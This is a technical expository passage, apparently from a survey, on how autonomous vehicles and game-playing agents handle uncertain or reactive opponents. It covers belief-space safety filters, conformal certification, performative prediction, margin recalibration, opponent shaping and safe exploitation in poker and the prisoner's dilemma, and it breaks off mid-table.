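When the opponent behaved as modelled, the belief-space policy was as safe as the worst-case policy and took about a quarter less time. Seeing no failures in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent, but in theory the rate here is zero. When the opponent did not behave as modelled, the belief-space policy was almost as unsafe as the contingency policy. It was faster than the worst-case policy only because it ruled out some of the opponent's actions, so it lost its protection when the opponent took them.

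A larger test added nine possible destinations and let the person move freely. Hu and colleagues could no longer solve the equation exactly, so they trained neural networks against an adversarial opponent. The belief-space policy failed in 5.7 percent of trials when the opponent respected the inference hypothesis and in 36.4 percent when it didn't have to. The worst-case policy failed in 22.3 percent of trials with that restriction and 8.1 percent without it. An exact worst-case policy should have avoided failure from any safe start, so these failures show that the networks were only approximate. The worst-case policy was also so cautious that it left over 80 percent of trials unfinished against either adversary.

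When the other agent was an ordinary simulated person heading for a destination with some random variation, the belief-space policy failed in 0.5 percent of trials and the worst-case policy failed in 5.2 percent. The opponent model made the car safer and faster with simulated people who were not trying to fool it. Like the results of the adversarial attacks on game-playing agents, the 36.4 percent figure is not an estimate of how often an ordinary person would cause a failure.

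### Certifying the filter where inference is reliable

The trained networks have no proof of safety, and the inference hypothesis is hard to guarantee, so *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) certifies the filter by testing it. The direct approach simulates 20,000 random starting situations from the learned safe set for ten seconds each, against the same adversarial opponent. The car failed in 438 of these runs. Its inference was wrong in 475 runs, and 338 of those (71 percent) ended in failure. When the inference was right, about 0.5 percent of runs failed.

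To identify in advance where the inference is likely to work, Hu trained a classifier to predict from the starting situation whether the opponent's actions would stay within the car's inferred set for the whole run. On test data, it rejected 4.67 percent of starting situations and misclassified 0.92 percent. Hu then ran another 20,000 simulations from situations in the learned safe set that the classifier had accepted. The failures fell to 107, and in 101 of them the inference had gone wrong even though the classifier had predicted it would hold.

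A statistical test based on conformal prediction turns these counts into guarantees. If $m$ of $N$ runs fail, it certifies a failure rate of at most $\eta$ when

$$\sum_{i=0}^{m} \binom{N}{i}\, \eta^{i} (1-\eta)^{N-i} \le 10^{-5}$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $m$ or fewer failures if the true failure rate were $\eta$. With a true rate of 0.79 percent, 20,000 runs would produce 158 failures on average, and 107 or fewer would be extremely unlikely. The method therefore certifies a safety rate of 99.21 percent for the accepted situations. The direct method certifies 97.34 percent for the whole learned safe set. To reach 99.21 percent, it has to shrink that set, and it then rejects many more starting situations.

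In use, the car checks at the start of each encounter whether the classifier accepts the situation. If it doesn't, the car switches to a more cautious filter or hands control to a human driver. The certificate does not cover this fallback, so the car's overall safety also depends on how well it works. A human driver may have little time to react if the classifier rejects a situation in the middle of traffic.

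The certificate also applies only to the opponent policy that Hu simulated. That policy was adversarial, and Hu expects less aggressive opponents to cause no more failures than it did. But a different adversary might find situations in which the classifier wrongly marks the inference as reliable. The proof assumes that the filter does not change the distribution of encounters, which may be false if people react to how the car drives.

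### An opponent model in network defence

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) compares learners with and without an opponent model in CAGE Challenge 4, a simulation of a company network under attack. Five defending agents can inspect machines, block traffic or restore an infected machine, which temporarily takes it offline. To limit downtime, the defenders may restore machines at most 50 times per episode. They also have limits on firewall changes and on restoring machines without visible evidence of an attack.

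ACD³-GAT, the learner with an opponent model, uses a memory network to summarise past observations as a set of numbers representing the attacker's hidden state. Silva compared it with two simpler learners that read the network's structure in the same way. Each learner had three training runs, with 200 test episodes per run.

| Learner | Average number of restorations | Episodes over the budget of 50 |
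|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-GAT, no safety constraint | 355.4 | 100% |
| C-MAPPO-GAT, with cost control | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| ACD³-GAT, with cost control and an opponent model | 48.2 | 13.8% |

Most of the improvement came with the cost control, which puts an adjustable weight on each cost and screens actions when a budget is nearly used up. The learner with the opponent model stayed within the budget on average, but by so little that it exceeded the budget in about one episode in seven.

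This does not show that opponent models make defenders less safe, because other parts of ACD³-GAT could also have changed the result. It has an input for the remaining budget, a measure of rare but costly episodes, and a check on how an action's effects might spread through the network. A fair test would compare the same defender with and without the opponent model.

The downtime budget is also a weak test of an opponent model. It counts the defenders' own actions, so a defender can meet it by restoring fewer machines, without predicting the attacker. By contrast, whether a car meets its collision budget at the junction depends on the other driver. Silva did test the defenders against an attacker that learned to exploit them. In the worst case, both constrained learners lost less performance than the unconstrained one.

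### Types that are missing or change

Bayes' rule compares the types on the list with one another, but it does not test whether any of them is right. In the road-crossing simulation, a pedestrian can move at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, while a Segway rider can move at up to 8 metres per second in only one direction, such as south. The car expects speeds around the middle of each range, which is standing still for the pedestrian and 4 metres per second south for the Segway rider. A cyclist crossing north at 6 metres per second would fit neither type.

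The cyclist's speed fits both types poorly, but it fits the Segway rider much worse. If the car expects speeds to vary with a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, a single observation raises its belief in "pedestrian" from 50 to 99.97 percent. The car is then almost certain that the other agent cannot move faster than 2 metres per second, although the cyclist is moving at three times that speed.

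Lowering the threshold would not help, because neither type's set of actions includes the cyclist's action. The worst-case policy in Hu and colleagues' tests has the same gap, since it protects only against the listed types. A designer can add a catch-all type that might do anything physically possible. While that type remains above the threshold, the car returns to full worst-case protection. Once the evidence favours a more specific type, the car drops the catch-all type and loses that protection.

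Nobody can be sure that a list of opponent types is complete, especially when opponents learn. Few designers would have listed an opponent that beats the simulated runner described earlier by lying contorted on the ground.

An opponent can also change from one listed type to another. The update above assumes that a driver's type stays the same, so a long record of good behaviour makes the car slow to notice a change. After ten brakings in a row, the odds that the driver is careful are about a million to one. If the driver then becomes hurried and holds speed, the probability of "hurried" takes 13 steps to rise above 0.1, compared with one step after only two brakings. A deceptive driver could exploit this by behaving carefully until the car is nearly certain that the driver is careful.

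In one example from Hu and colleagues, the car recovered from a bad starting belief and a sudden change in a person's behavior. The car initially assigned a probability of 0.92 to the person not crossing the road and 0.01 to each of eight other destinations, all below the threshold of 0.05. The person crossed anyway, then abruptly turned back after six seconds, which broke the inference hypothesis. With the belief-space policy, the car updated its belief in time and reached its target. It hit the person under both the most-likely-type and contingency policies, and under the worst-case policy it stopped and ran out of time. But this was a single run, and the 36.4 percent failure rate in the larger test shows that the car often does not recover when an adversary breaks the inference hypothesis.

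A designer can make the belief respond faster by allowing for a small chance that the type changes at each step. If the car in the junction example assumes a 1 percent chance, the probability it assigns to "hurried" never falls below about 0.3 percent, however often the driver brakes. After the driver becomes hurried, that probability passes 10 percent in three steps instead of 13. During those three steps the car still does not allow for acceleration, so it is not prepared for a driver who changes type and accelerates immediately.

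## When acting on a prediction changes the behaviour predicted

People may change their behaviour in response to the ego car's caution, as well as for unrelated reasons. Suppose a car keeps a margin of 2 metres around the path it predicts for a pedestrian. Its records show that, with that margin, 90 percent of pedestrians stay within 1 metre of the predicted path, so the designer cuts the margin to 1 metre. The car now passes closer and pedestrians step further aside, so the new margin no longer contains 90 percent of them. Containing that many would now take a margin of 1.25 metres.

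A *policy-induced shift* is a change in the other agents' behaviour caused by a change in the ego agent's own policy. It breaks the exchangeability that conformal prediction requires.

The designer could measure again after each change. Suppose the distance that contains 90 percent of pedestrians is $1.5 - 0.25r$ metres when the car's margin is $r$ metres. Starting from 2, the margin goes to 1, 1.25, 1.19 and 1.20, and settles at 1.2, where the measured error equals the margin. But the margin was too small at 1 metre and slightly too small at 1.19. If each metre of margin changed the error by more than a metre, the swings would grow instead of shrinking.

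### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of this problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let $\theta$ be the settings of a predictive model and $D(\theta)$ the distribution of outcomes $z$ once someone acts on its predictions. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how far the model is from the outcome. A model $\theta_{\text{PS}}$ is *performatively stable* if

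$$\theta_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

A stable model best predicts the behaviour that results from using it, so retraining it on that behaviour would not change it. The 1.2-metre margin is stable in the same sense.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a biased coin, and the same calculation works for a driver. The ego car predicts that the driver will yield with probability $p$. The higher $p$ is, the more confidently the car moves forward, and the more often the driver yields. Suppose the true probability of yielding is $0.6 + 0.3(p - 0.5)$. If the car first predicts 50 percent, the driver yields 60 percent of the time. If the car retrains and predicts 60 percent, the driver yields 63 percent of the time. With further retraining, the prediction settles at about 64.3 percent, where it matches the driver's behaviour.

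The stable prediction does not have the lowest possible loss. If the car always predicted 75 percent, the driver would yield 67.5 percent of the time, and the average squared error would fall from 0.230 to 0.225. The prediction would be wrong, but it would make the driver yield more consistently and so be easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss after allowing for its own effect on behaviour.

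*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that methods for finding stable points can converge to the model with the highest loss. For example, this happens if the driver yields with probability $0.5 + 0.6(p - 0.5)$ when the model predicts $p$. Retraining then leads to a prediction of 50 percent, which has a squared error of 0.25, and every other prediction has a lower error. The error falls to 0.2 if the model always predicts that the driver will yield, or always predicts that the driver won't. The driver yields 80 percent of the time in the first case and 20 percent in the second. With the junction's earlier numbers, crossing would be four times as dangerous in the second case, although the predictions are equally accurate. A designer therefore can't use stability or accuracy to measure safety.

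Retraining reaches a stable point if behaviour reacts weakly enough to the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure this reaction by $\varepsilon$, the most the distribution of outcomes can move when the model moves by one unit. The loss has minimum curvature $\gamma$, and $\beta$ limits how fast its slope can change. Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so the process converges if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. In the first driver example the factor is 0.3, so each round removes 70 percent of the remaining gap. If any of the theorem's conditions fails, retraining never settles in some cases.

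The problem is clearest when reactions are sudden. Suppose a car sounds its horn whenever it predicts at least a 50 percent chance that a pedestrian will step out. The horn always stops the pedestrian, who otherwise always steps out. The car is therefore always wrong, whether it predicts that the pedestrian will step out or wait. If it retrains on the latest outcome each time, its prediction alternates between the two forever.

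Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this problem by letting the predictor choose at random among several models. They prove that if a no-regret algorithm produces a series of models, an even mixture of them becomes stable as the series gets longer, however people react. Stable here means that no single model would have done noticeably better on the behaviour that the mixture produced. The result also covers several predictors that affect one another's data. They also report that when reactions are stronger than the earlier limit, finding a single stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game.

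In the horn example, a car that retrains on all its past data gradually approaches a prediction of one half, but the pedestrian keeps alternating between stepping out and waiting, so each prediction is off by about one half. The mixture is stable because no fixed prediction would do better on average, but the car still can't predict what the next pedestrian will do.

The original theory also assumes that a given model produces the same behaviour whenever someone uses it, so it doesn't cover pedestrians who grow bolder over months of meeting the same cautious car. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to behaviour that depends on every model used so far, but the extended result still concerns average loss rather than the chance of an accident.

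### Enlarging the margin before changing the policy

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim to keep the margin valid in every round, not only once it has settled. The car has a fixed prediction of the pedestrian's path. The error for an encounter is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any moment, so one margin covers the whole path. The method repeats four steps:

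1. The car plans its route with the current margin $r$ and follows that plan in many encounters.
2. From these encounters, the software calculates $q$, the error that the required share of pedestrians stay within under the present policy.
3. It calculates a new margin $r'$ that allows for how pedestrians might react to the next plan.
4. The car makes a new plan using $r'$.

The designer has to start with a margin that is already safe, for instance one large enough for any plan the car might follow.

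Step 3 is circular, because the reaction depends on the next plan and the next plan depends on the new margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues resolve this with two bounds. One limits how far a pedestrian's path can move for a given change in the car's controls, and the other limits how much the planner changes those controls for a given change in the margin. Their product is the sensitivity $\kappa$, the most a pedestrian's path can shift per metre of change in the margin.

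No pedestrian's error can then grow by more than $\kappa$ times the change in the margin, so the new margin is large enough if

$$r' \ge q + \kappa\,|r' - r|$$

If the measured error is no larger than the present margin, the margin can shrink. The last term is then $\kappa(r - r')$, and solving for the smallest $r'$ gives the first line below. If the error is larger than the margin, the term is $\kappa(r' - r)$ and the second line applies, provided that $\kappa$ is below 1:

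$$r' = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q + \kappa r}{1 + \kappa} & \text{if } q \le r \\[2ex] \dfrac{q - \kappa r}{1 - \kappa} & \text{if } q > r \end{cases}$$

With a sensitivity of 0.25, a margin of 2 metres and a measured error of 1 metre, the new margin is $(1 + 0.5)/1.25 = 1.2$ metres. Because the margin has changed by 0.8 metres, pedestrians can shift by at most $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.2$ metres, and the new margin covers this shift plus the measured error. The pedestrians in the opening example need exactly this margin. The designer who went straight to 1 metre did not allow for their reaction.

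If the measured error then rises to 1.3 metres, the next margin is $(1.3 - 0.3)/0.75$, or about 1.33 metres. This is slightly larger than the error because pedestrians may react to the new margin too. With a sensitivity of 0.25, cutting the margin by 0.8 metres could have raised the true error to at most 1.2 metres. The designer should also investigate the extra 0.1 metres, which must come from chance variation in the records, a sensitivity set too low, or a change in behaviour that the car did not cause.

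With 1,000 encounters and a target of 90 percent, the method allows for chance variation by using the 939th smallest error, whereas basic conformal prediction would use the 901st. This gives 95 percent confidence in each round that the next margin will cover at least 90 percent of paths. Each margin can still have up to a 5 percent chance of falling short, so the chance that at least one does over 20 rounds could be as high as 64 percent. The car also needs a plan that keeps clear of the enlarged margin, and there may be no such plan in a crowd.

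Proving that the margin settles requires a stricter condition, $\kappa < 1/3$, and the existence of a stable margin. Let $e$ be the distance between the present margin and the stable one. Apart from sampling error, the measured error can differ from the stable margin by up to $\kappa e$, and the update formula can add another $\kappa e$. When the margin is growing, the formula divides the total by $1 - \kappa$, so each round multiplies the distance by at most $2\kappa/(1-\kappa)$. This factor is about 0.67 when $\kappa = 0.25$ and reaches 1 when $\kappa = 1/3$. Above $1/3$, the margin may still settle, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

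A reliable value for $\kappa$ is hard to find. The theoretical bound grows exponentially with the length of the plan. If a small difference in movement can grow by 10 percent per step, it can become 117 times as large after 50 steps. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the sensitivity from data instead, which adds another chance of error.

The bounds also assume that a small change in the car's driving can change anyone's path only slightly. This is plausible for a pedestrian who is walking around the car, but less so for one who is deciding whether to step into the road. If the car approaches slightly more slowly, that person may cross instead of waiting and end up several metres from the predicted position. The same problem arises with a driver deciding whether to yield, so the method may work better for adjusting a manoeuvre than for choosing between manoeuvres.

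### Covering a path and avoiding a collision

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car and pedestrian. The pedestrian walked at a steady speed but moved away from the car as it came near, a reaction the researchers deliberately left out of the predictor. The target was to cover 90 percent of pedestrians' paths. The margin shrank over several rounds and settled near 0.78 in the simulation's units of distance. Path coverage and the share of runs without a safety violation both stayed at the target.

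Two other methods used fixed margins near 0.54. One calculated its margin from pedestrians who did not react to the car, and the other from first-round data only. Their coverage of the pedestrian's path fell almost to zero. A third method remeasured the error every round but did not allow for the next reaction. Its coverage was also close to zero in the early rounds, then recovered once the margin settled.

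The collapse was so complete partly because the simulated pedestrians were so alike. Random variation typically moved them only about 0.1 to either side over the whole run, so most stepped aside by a similar distance, and a margin too small for one pedestrian was too small for nearly all of them. Real pedestrians vary more, so coverage would probably fall more gradually.

Poor coverage does not mean that the car hit anyone. The simulated pedestrian left the predicted path by moving away from the car, which makes a collision less likely. The two cannot collide as long as the pedestrian stays inside the margin and the car stays clear of it. That guarantee is lost once the pedestrian leaves the margin, whether towards the car or away from it. A person who stepped towards the car would reduce coverage by just as much but be in far more danger.

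In another test, one quadcopter flew among five others. Its margin shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre within five rounds, while path coverage stayed above 90 percent and its reward for progress rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. The methods with fixed margins stayed at about 1.31 metres and received less reward.

However, none of the methods caused a collision, even those that ignored the other quadcopters' reactions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had trained together, with every agent trying to avoid collisions. These quadcopters had learned to respond to careful neighbours, and their behaviour changed little when the ego quadcopter's margin changed. The test therefore shows that the method can make a quadcopter faster without losing coverage, but it doesn't show that the method prevents collisions that other methods would cause.

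The sensitivity in this test was 0.6, well outside the range where convergence is guaranteed. Under the general bound, the distance from the stable margin could triple each round. The margin settled anyway, probably because it was shrinking. The formula for a shrinking margin divides by $1 + \kappa$ instead of $1 - \kappa$, so each round multiplies the distance by at most 0.75, again ignoring sampling error. Convergence would not have been guaranteed if the margin had started too small and had to grow.

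### Recalibrating until the margin settles

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a simpler method. The ego agent starts with no margin, records its encounters, calculates a margin for each of the next ten time steps, and then records new encounters using those margins. In each round it moves only 80 or 90 percent of the way to the newly calculated margin, which limits how much the others' behaviour can shift at once. It stops when the margin barely changes between rounds. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of performative prediction, describes a similar technique that slows retraining to prevent large jumps between models.

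The convergence condition resembles the one for performative prediction. Let $L_{\text{MPC}}$ be the most that everyone's movements can change for each unit of change in the margin, and $L_{\text{CP}}$ the most that the calculated margin can change for each unit of change in those movements. If

$$L_{\text{MPC}} \cdot L_{\text{CP}} < 1$$

then a change in the margin produces a smaller change in the next one, and the process converges. This is less demanding than a sensitivity below one third, but the resulting safety guarantee applies only to the stable margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' guarantee covers every round.

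The difference showed in simulations of two vehicles crossing each other's paths. Without a margin, 42.5 percent of runs ended in a collision. The first margin reduced the collision rate to zero but was wider than necessary. The next correction narrowed it too much, and the rate rose to 6.5 percent before falling to 2.5 and then 0.5 percent. A designer could accept a temporary rise in collisions in a simulator but not on a road.

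The table compares four methods across 200 test runs. A prediction counts as missed if the other vehicle was outside the margin, and a run succeeds if the ego vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds without a collision. The designers allowed 15 percent of predictions to miss with two vehicles and 10 percent with three.

| Method | Two vehicles: collisions / missed predictions / success | Three vehicles: collisions / missed predictions / success |
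|---|---|---|
| No margin | 43% / – / 57% | 35.2% / – / 24.5% |
| Margin calculated once | 0% / 0.3% / 90.5% | 2.3% / 40.4% / 88.5% |
| Margin recalculated repeatedly | 0.5% / 12.4% / 96.5% | 1% / 11% / 87.5% |
| Margin recalculated and predictor retrained | 1.5% / 4.1% / 97% | 0% / 7.1% / 97% |

Calculating the margin once caused opposite errors in the two settings. With two vehicles, the margin was far too wide, and the ego vehicle sometimes got stuck. With three vehicles, all of which used margins, it was too narrow and missed four times as many predictions as allowed. So a designer who doesn't know which way the others will react can't fix the problem by always making the margin a little wider.

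Binny and Dixit report that success rate improved by up to 9.6 percent. This is a relative gain, from 88.5 to 97 percent with three vehicles, or 8.5 percentage points. The gain also required retraining the predictor. Recalculating the margin without retraining reduced collisions but gave a slightly lower success rate than calculating it once. With two vehicles, the version with retraining succeeded more often because it got stuck less, but it had three collisions in 200 runs, while the single wide margin had none.

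The three-vehicle test also shows that margins can stop changing and then start again. Recalculation without retraining met the stopping rule after four rounds, but the margins began to swing again when Binny and Dixit continued. The swings were larger when each round moved further towards the new margin. The vehicles had done better after two rounds, with 89.5 percent success and 9.8 percent of predictions missed, than after four. Binny and Dixit conclude that the point where the margins settled is unstable, so small departures from it grow.

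### Influencing how others learn

Both conformal methods treat the others' reactions as something to allow for. An agent can also try to influence those reactions, which researchers call *opponent shaping*. In 2018 Foerster and colleagues introduced an early method, LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. An ordinary learner looks for the settings $\theta_1$ of its policy that maximise its return $J_1$ while the opponent's settings $\theta_2$ stay fixed. A LOLA agent imagines the opponent taking one learning step to improve its own return $J_2$, and maximises

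$$J_1\big(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \eta \nabla_{\theta_2} J_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of that step. Because the step depends on $\theta_1$, the agent can prefer behaviour that teaches the opponent something useful, even if it earns less at first.

At the junction, such an agent could stop a driver from learning that driverless cars always give way. Suppose the driver yields 90 percent of the time at first. The driver gradually yields more if the ego car crosses in over half of their encounters, and less if it crosses in fewer. The car's risk budget of 0.002 per encounter allows it to cross in 20 percent of encounters. If it crosses that often, the driver learns to yield less, and the car has to wait even more often.

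A shaping car might cross in 60 percent of encounters instead. The driver would learn to yield more, but the risk would start at 0.006, three times the budget. If the driver's yielding rises by one percentage point every 100 encounters, the car exceeds its budget for the first 700 encounters. The expected number of collisions in that time is about 2.9, while the budget allows 1.4. Afterwards, the car could cross three times as often as before and stay within its budget. A car that has to meet the budget from the start could never teach the driver this way, because the driver learns through exposure to the risk of a crash.

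Some influence requires giving up much less, such as the left turn that got the person to reveal their type in the earlier Segway simulation. A car could similarly move forward a little to signal that it intends to cross, as long as it can still stop. But people might stop responding to the signal if the car never follows through on it.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) tested a later shaping method, Advantage Alignment, on a shared risk. In the simulation, companies could spend money on reducing climate damage, which benefits everyone but costs the company that pays. The method raises the value an agent places on actions that help others when the agent has recently done better than expected, and lowers it when the agent has done worse.

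The shaping agents ended with more total wealth and spent less on prevention than ordinary learners, including those given an added reward for such spending. But the final climate risk was the same, a 48 percent chance of at least one damaging event, which is the lowest the simulation allows. Duque and colleagues also had to make prevention 70 times as effective as in the original simulation before private and shared interests clearly conflicted. Their agents trained by self-play, so the experiment does not show that an agent could shape an unfamiliar agent that learns differently.

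In *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, Woodrow Wang and colleagues (2021) address non-stationarity more directly by rewarding an agent for steering its partner towards a strategy that stays the same from one encounter to the next. A partner that stops changing is easier to predict, and the agent's estimates of risk stay valid for longer. But a stable strategy can still be dangerous, like that of a driver who never yields. This influence reduces risk only if the agent also accounts for how dangerous the partner's settled behaviour is, and stays within its safety budget while the partner is still changing.

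## Adapting to an opponent without becoming exploitable

An agent can exploit another agent's habits without trying to change them. But it must depart from its most cautious policy to do so, and an opponent that notices can exploit the departure. Researchers who study competitive games therefore use "safe" in a second sense, to mean that there is a limit on how much an agent can lose when its opponent model is wrong or its opponent changes.

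Exploitability measures an agent's losses only relative to the best average result it could guarantee. That result may itself be bad, so limiting exploitability is different from avoiding a failure event. The courier in the earlier example has zero exploitability when choosing between the two roads at random, but is still robbed on half the trips.

The two meanings coincide if the score is the probability of failure and the agent has an option with no risk. At the junction, the ego car can always wait, which carries no collision risk. If its collision risk never exceeds that of waiting by more than 0.002, whatever the other driver does, it also meets its safety budget of 0.002, but it has to drive as if the other driver never yields.

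### The price of exploiting a habit

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. An agent that plays each move a third of the time averages zero against any opponent, the most it can guarantee. Suppose the agent believes its opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Ego agent's policy | Average gain if the model is right | Largest average loss if it is wrong |
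|---|---|---|
| Each move one third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |
| Paper with weight 0.2, otherwise all three moves equally | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Rock 5/15, paper 8/15, scissors 2/15 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Against an opponent that favours rock, always playing paper earns the most, but it loses every round if the opponent switches to scissors. Playing paper in a fifth of rounds and choosing uniformly at random in the rest cuts both the gain and the possible loss to a fifth. A policy that plays paper with probability 8/15 earns twice as much as that mixture for the same risk, because it plays scissors, which loses to rock, less often.

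A policy is *ε-safe* if its exploitability is at most ε. The 8/15 policy is the best 0.2-safe response to this opponent. Finding the best ε-safe response is easy here but much harder in a large game.

### Restricted Nash response

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) gives a way to adapt to a poker opponent without becoming exploitable. It modifies the game so that the opponent must follow the ego agent's model of it with probability $p$ and may otherwise play any policy. The ego agent cannot see which case applies. Its equilibrium policy in the modified game is called a *restricted Nash response*. With $p = 0$ this is an equilibrium policy of the original game, and with $p = 1$ it is a best response to the model.

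Johanson and colleagues prove that for any $p$ above zero, the result is the best ε-safe response for some value of ε. A designer can therefore calculate responses for several values of $p$ and choose one with an acceptable worst case. The worst-case loss rises in jumps as $p$ increases. In rock-paper-scissors with the same opponent model, the response stays uniform until $p$ reaches two thirds, because the opponent can use its free choices to cancel out the model's extra rock. Between two thirds and eight ninths, the response is one third rock and two thirds paper. Above eight ninths it is always paper, so a small increase in $p$ past that point triples the possible loss.

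In two-player limit Texas hold'em, the researchers first measured how badly a pure best response to one opponent does against others. They usually built each opponent model from 5 million observed hands. Wins and losses are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and a player that always folds loses 750. The best response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 against A60, but lost 701 to another weak program and 620 to a near-equilibrium program. The near-equilibrium program lost to none of its seven opponents, but won only 93 against A60.

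A60 also beat all six of the best responses designed for other programs. General strength predicted the winner poorly, as it did when a weak adversary beat KataGo.

Restricted Nash responses offered a much better compromise. For two of the programs, Johanson and colleagues plotted the response's winnings against its exploitability at different values of $p$, and found that responses that won slightly less were much less exploitable. They calculated these curves in a simplified version of poker, so the figures for the full game may differ.

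*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends the idea to games with several players or without strictly opposed interests. Each opponent follows its model with a probability chosen for that opponent, and otherwise plays a best response.

All these limits assume that the agent knows what it can guarantee. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) points out that successful programs for large poker games compute their equilibrium in a simplified game. An agent may therefore be exploitable even if it doesn't try to exploit anyone. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the traditional standard is too strict for this reason. It proposes *Adaptation Safety*, which requires only that adapting not make the agent more exploitable than it already was. This standard is more realistic, but it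 gives little protection if the original policy was weak.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

An agent that accepts a possible loss of 0.2 in every round could lose 200 points over 1,000 rounds. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm proposed a stricter rule for repeated games, which they called *Risk What You've Won in Expectation*. The agent keeps a balance that starts at zero, and repeats three steps:

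1. It considers only policies whose worst expected loss is no larger than its balance.
2. It plays the one that does best against its opponent model.
3. It sees the opponent's move, calculates how its policy does against that move on average, and adds the difference from its guaranteed result to the balance.

The third step averages over the agent's own random choices, so a lucky win does not increase the balance. Because the balance can never fall below zero, the agent's expected payoff over the whole match is at least what an equilibrium policy would guarantee, whatever the opponent does.

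In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, an agent following this rule can never start taking risks. Uniform play averages zero against every move, so even an opponent that always plays rock adds nothing to the balance. Suppose the opponent can also pass, which gives the agent a point. After one pass, the agent can play a 0.2-safe policy for at least five rounds. If the opponent favours rock as the model predicts, the 8/15 policy adds an average of 0.1 to the balance per round, and the agent can gradually take larger risks. An opponent that passes to lure the agent into a trap can win back only the points it gave away.

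This rule makes sense for points or money, where a gain can offset a loss. But the hundred times another driver has yielded do not make up for a collision at the next crossing, so a car should not use the rule to justify taking larger physical risks.

### Cooperating with a partner that may defect

An agent that refuses all risk can't start cooperating. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In its version, each agent gets 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets nothing. An agent can guarantee itself 0.25 by always defecting, and cooperating puts that amount at risk.

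The ARCTIC method gives the agent a small initial stake, or *risk capital*, that it is willing to lose. When the agent gains from cooperating, it adds the gain to its stake, which lets it cooperate more.

This can work quickly. Suppose two agents each start with a stake of 0.01 and can tell how likely the other was to cooperate. Each can cooperate with probability 0.04, because $0.04 \times 0.25 = 0.01$. If both do, each expects 0.27, which is 0.02 more than its guarantee, so its stake rises to 0.03. The stake triples every round, so the agents cooperate with probabilities of 0.04, 0.12 and 0.36 in the first three rounds, and all the time from the fourth round on. If they could see only each other's moves, the process would be much less reliable, because a partner that cooperates 4 percent of the time will usually defect in the first round, and that would use up the whole stake.

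Roman and colleagues show that safety and cooperation conflict less in longer interactions. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating benefits an agent only if the other agent also cooperates, ARCTIC agents cooperated while limiting how much they could lose to an adversary.

The limit still allows very uneven payoffs. Suppose the ego agent always cooperates and its partner does so only 40 percent of the time. The ego agent then averages 0.30 and the partner 0.90. Because 0.30 is above the guaranteed 0.25, the stake keeps growing and the ego agent keeps cooperating. ARCTIC also requires the guaranteed payoff and a definition of which actions count as cooperation, and neither is obvious on a road.

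### Adapting learned policies

Poker programs can search a tree of possible moves, but a robot that moves continuously has no such tree. Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, adapt neural-network policies instead. Before their agent meets the new opponent, they train five ego policies and five opponent policies against one another. The five opponent policies form an *ensemble*, which serves as a rough substitute for an equilibrium policy.

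The ego agent then collects a small record of the new opponent's behaviour and trains an opponent model $\pi$ to minimise

$$D(\pi) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{imitate}}(\pi) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{learn}}(\pi)$$

The first term, $D$, measures how easily a trained classifier can tell the model's behaviour from the ensemble's, which keeps the model close to strong play. The second is large when the model fails to reproduce the recorded actions. The third is large when the model does badly against the current ego agent, which pushes the model to keep finding new weaknesses in that agent. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ scale the last two terms. Training alternates between the model and the ego agent, with one small step for each.

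Shen and How tested this on two simulated robots, a swimmer and an ant. The ego agent controlled some of the robot's joints and tried to move it forward, while an opponent controlled the rest and tried to move it back. Shen and How trained a first exploiter to beat the ego agent, which had never trained against this exploiter. The ego agent then received ten episodes of data (5,000 steps) on the exploiter and began to adapt. At the same time, a second exploiter started as a copy of the first and kept learning to beat the ego agent as it changed.

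In the table, adaptation is an agent's result against the first exploiter, and robustness is its result against the second. The scores are scaled so that an agent trained directly against the first exploiter gets 1 for adaptation and 0 for robustness, while one trained against the ensemble alone gets 0 for adaptation and 1 for robustness.

| Ego agent trained against | Swimmer: adaptation / robustness | Ant: adaptation / robustness |
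|---|---|---|
| The first exploiter itself | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| The ensemble only | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
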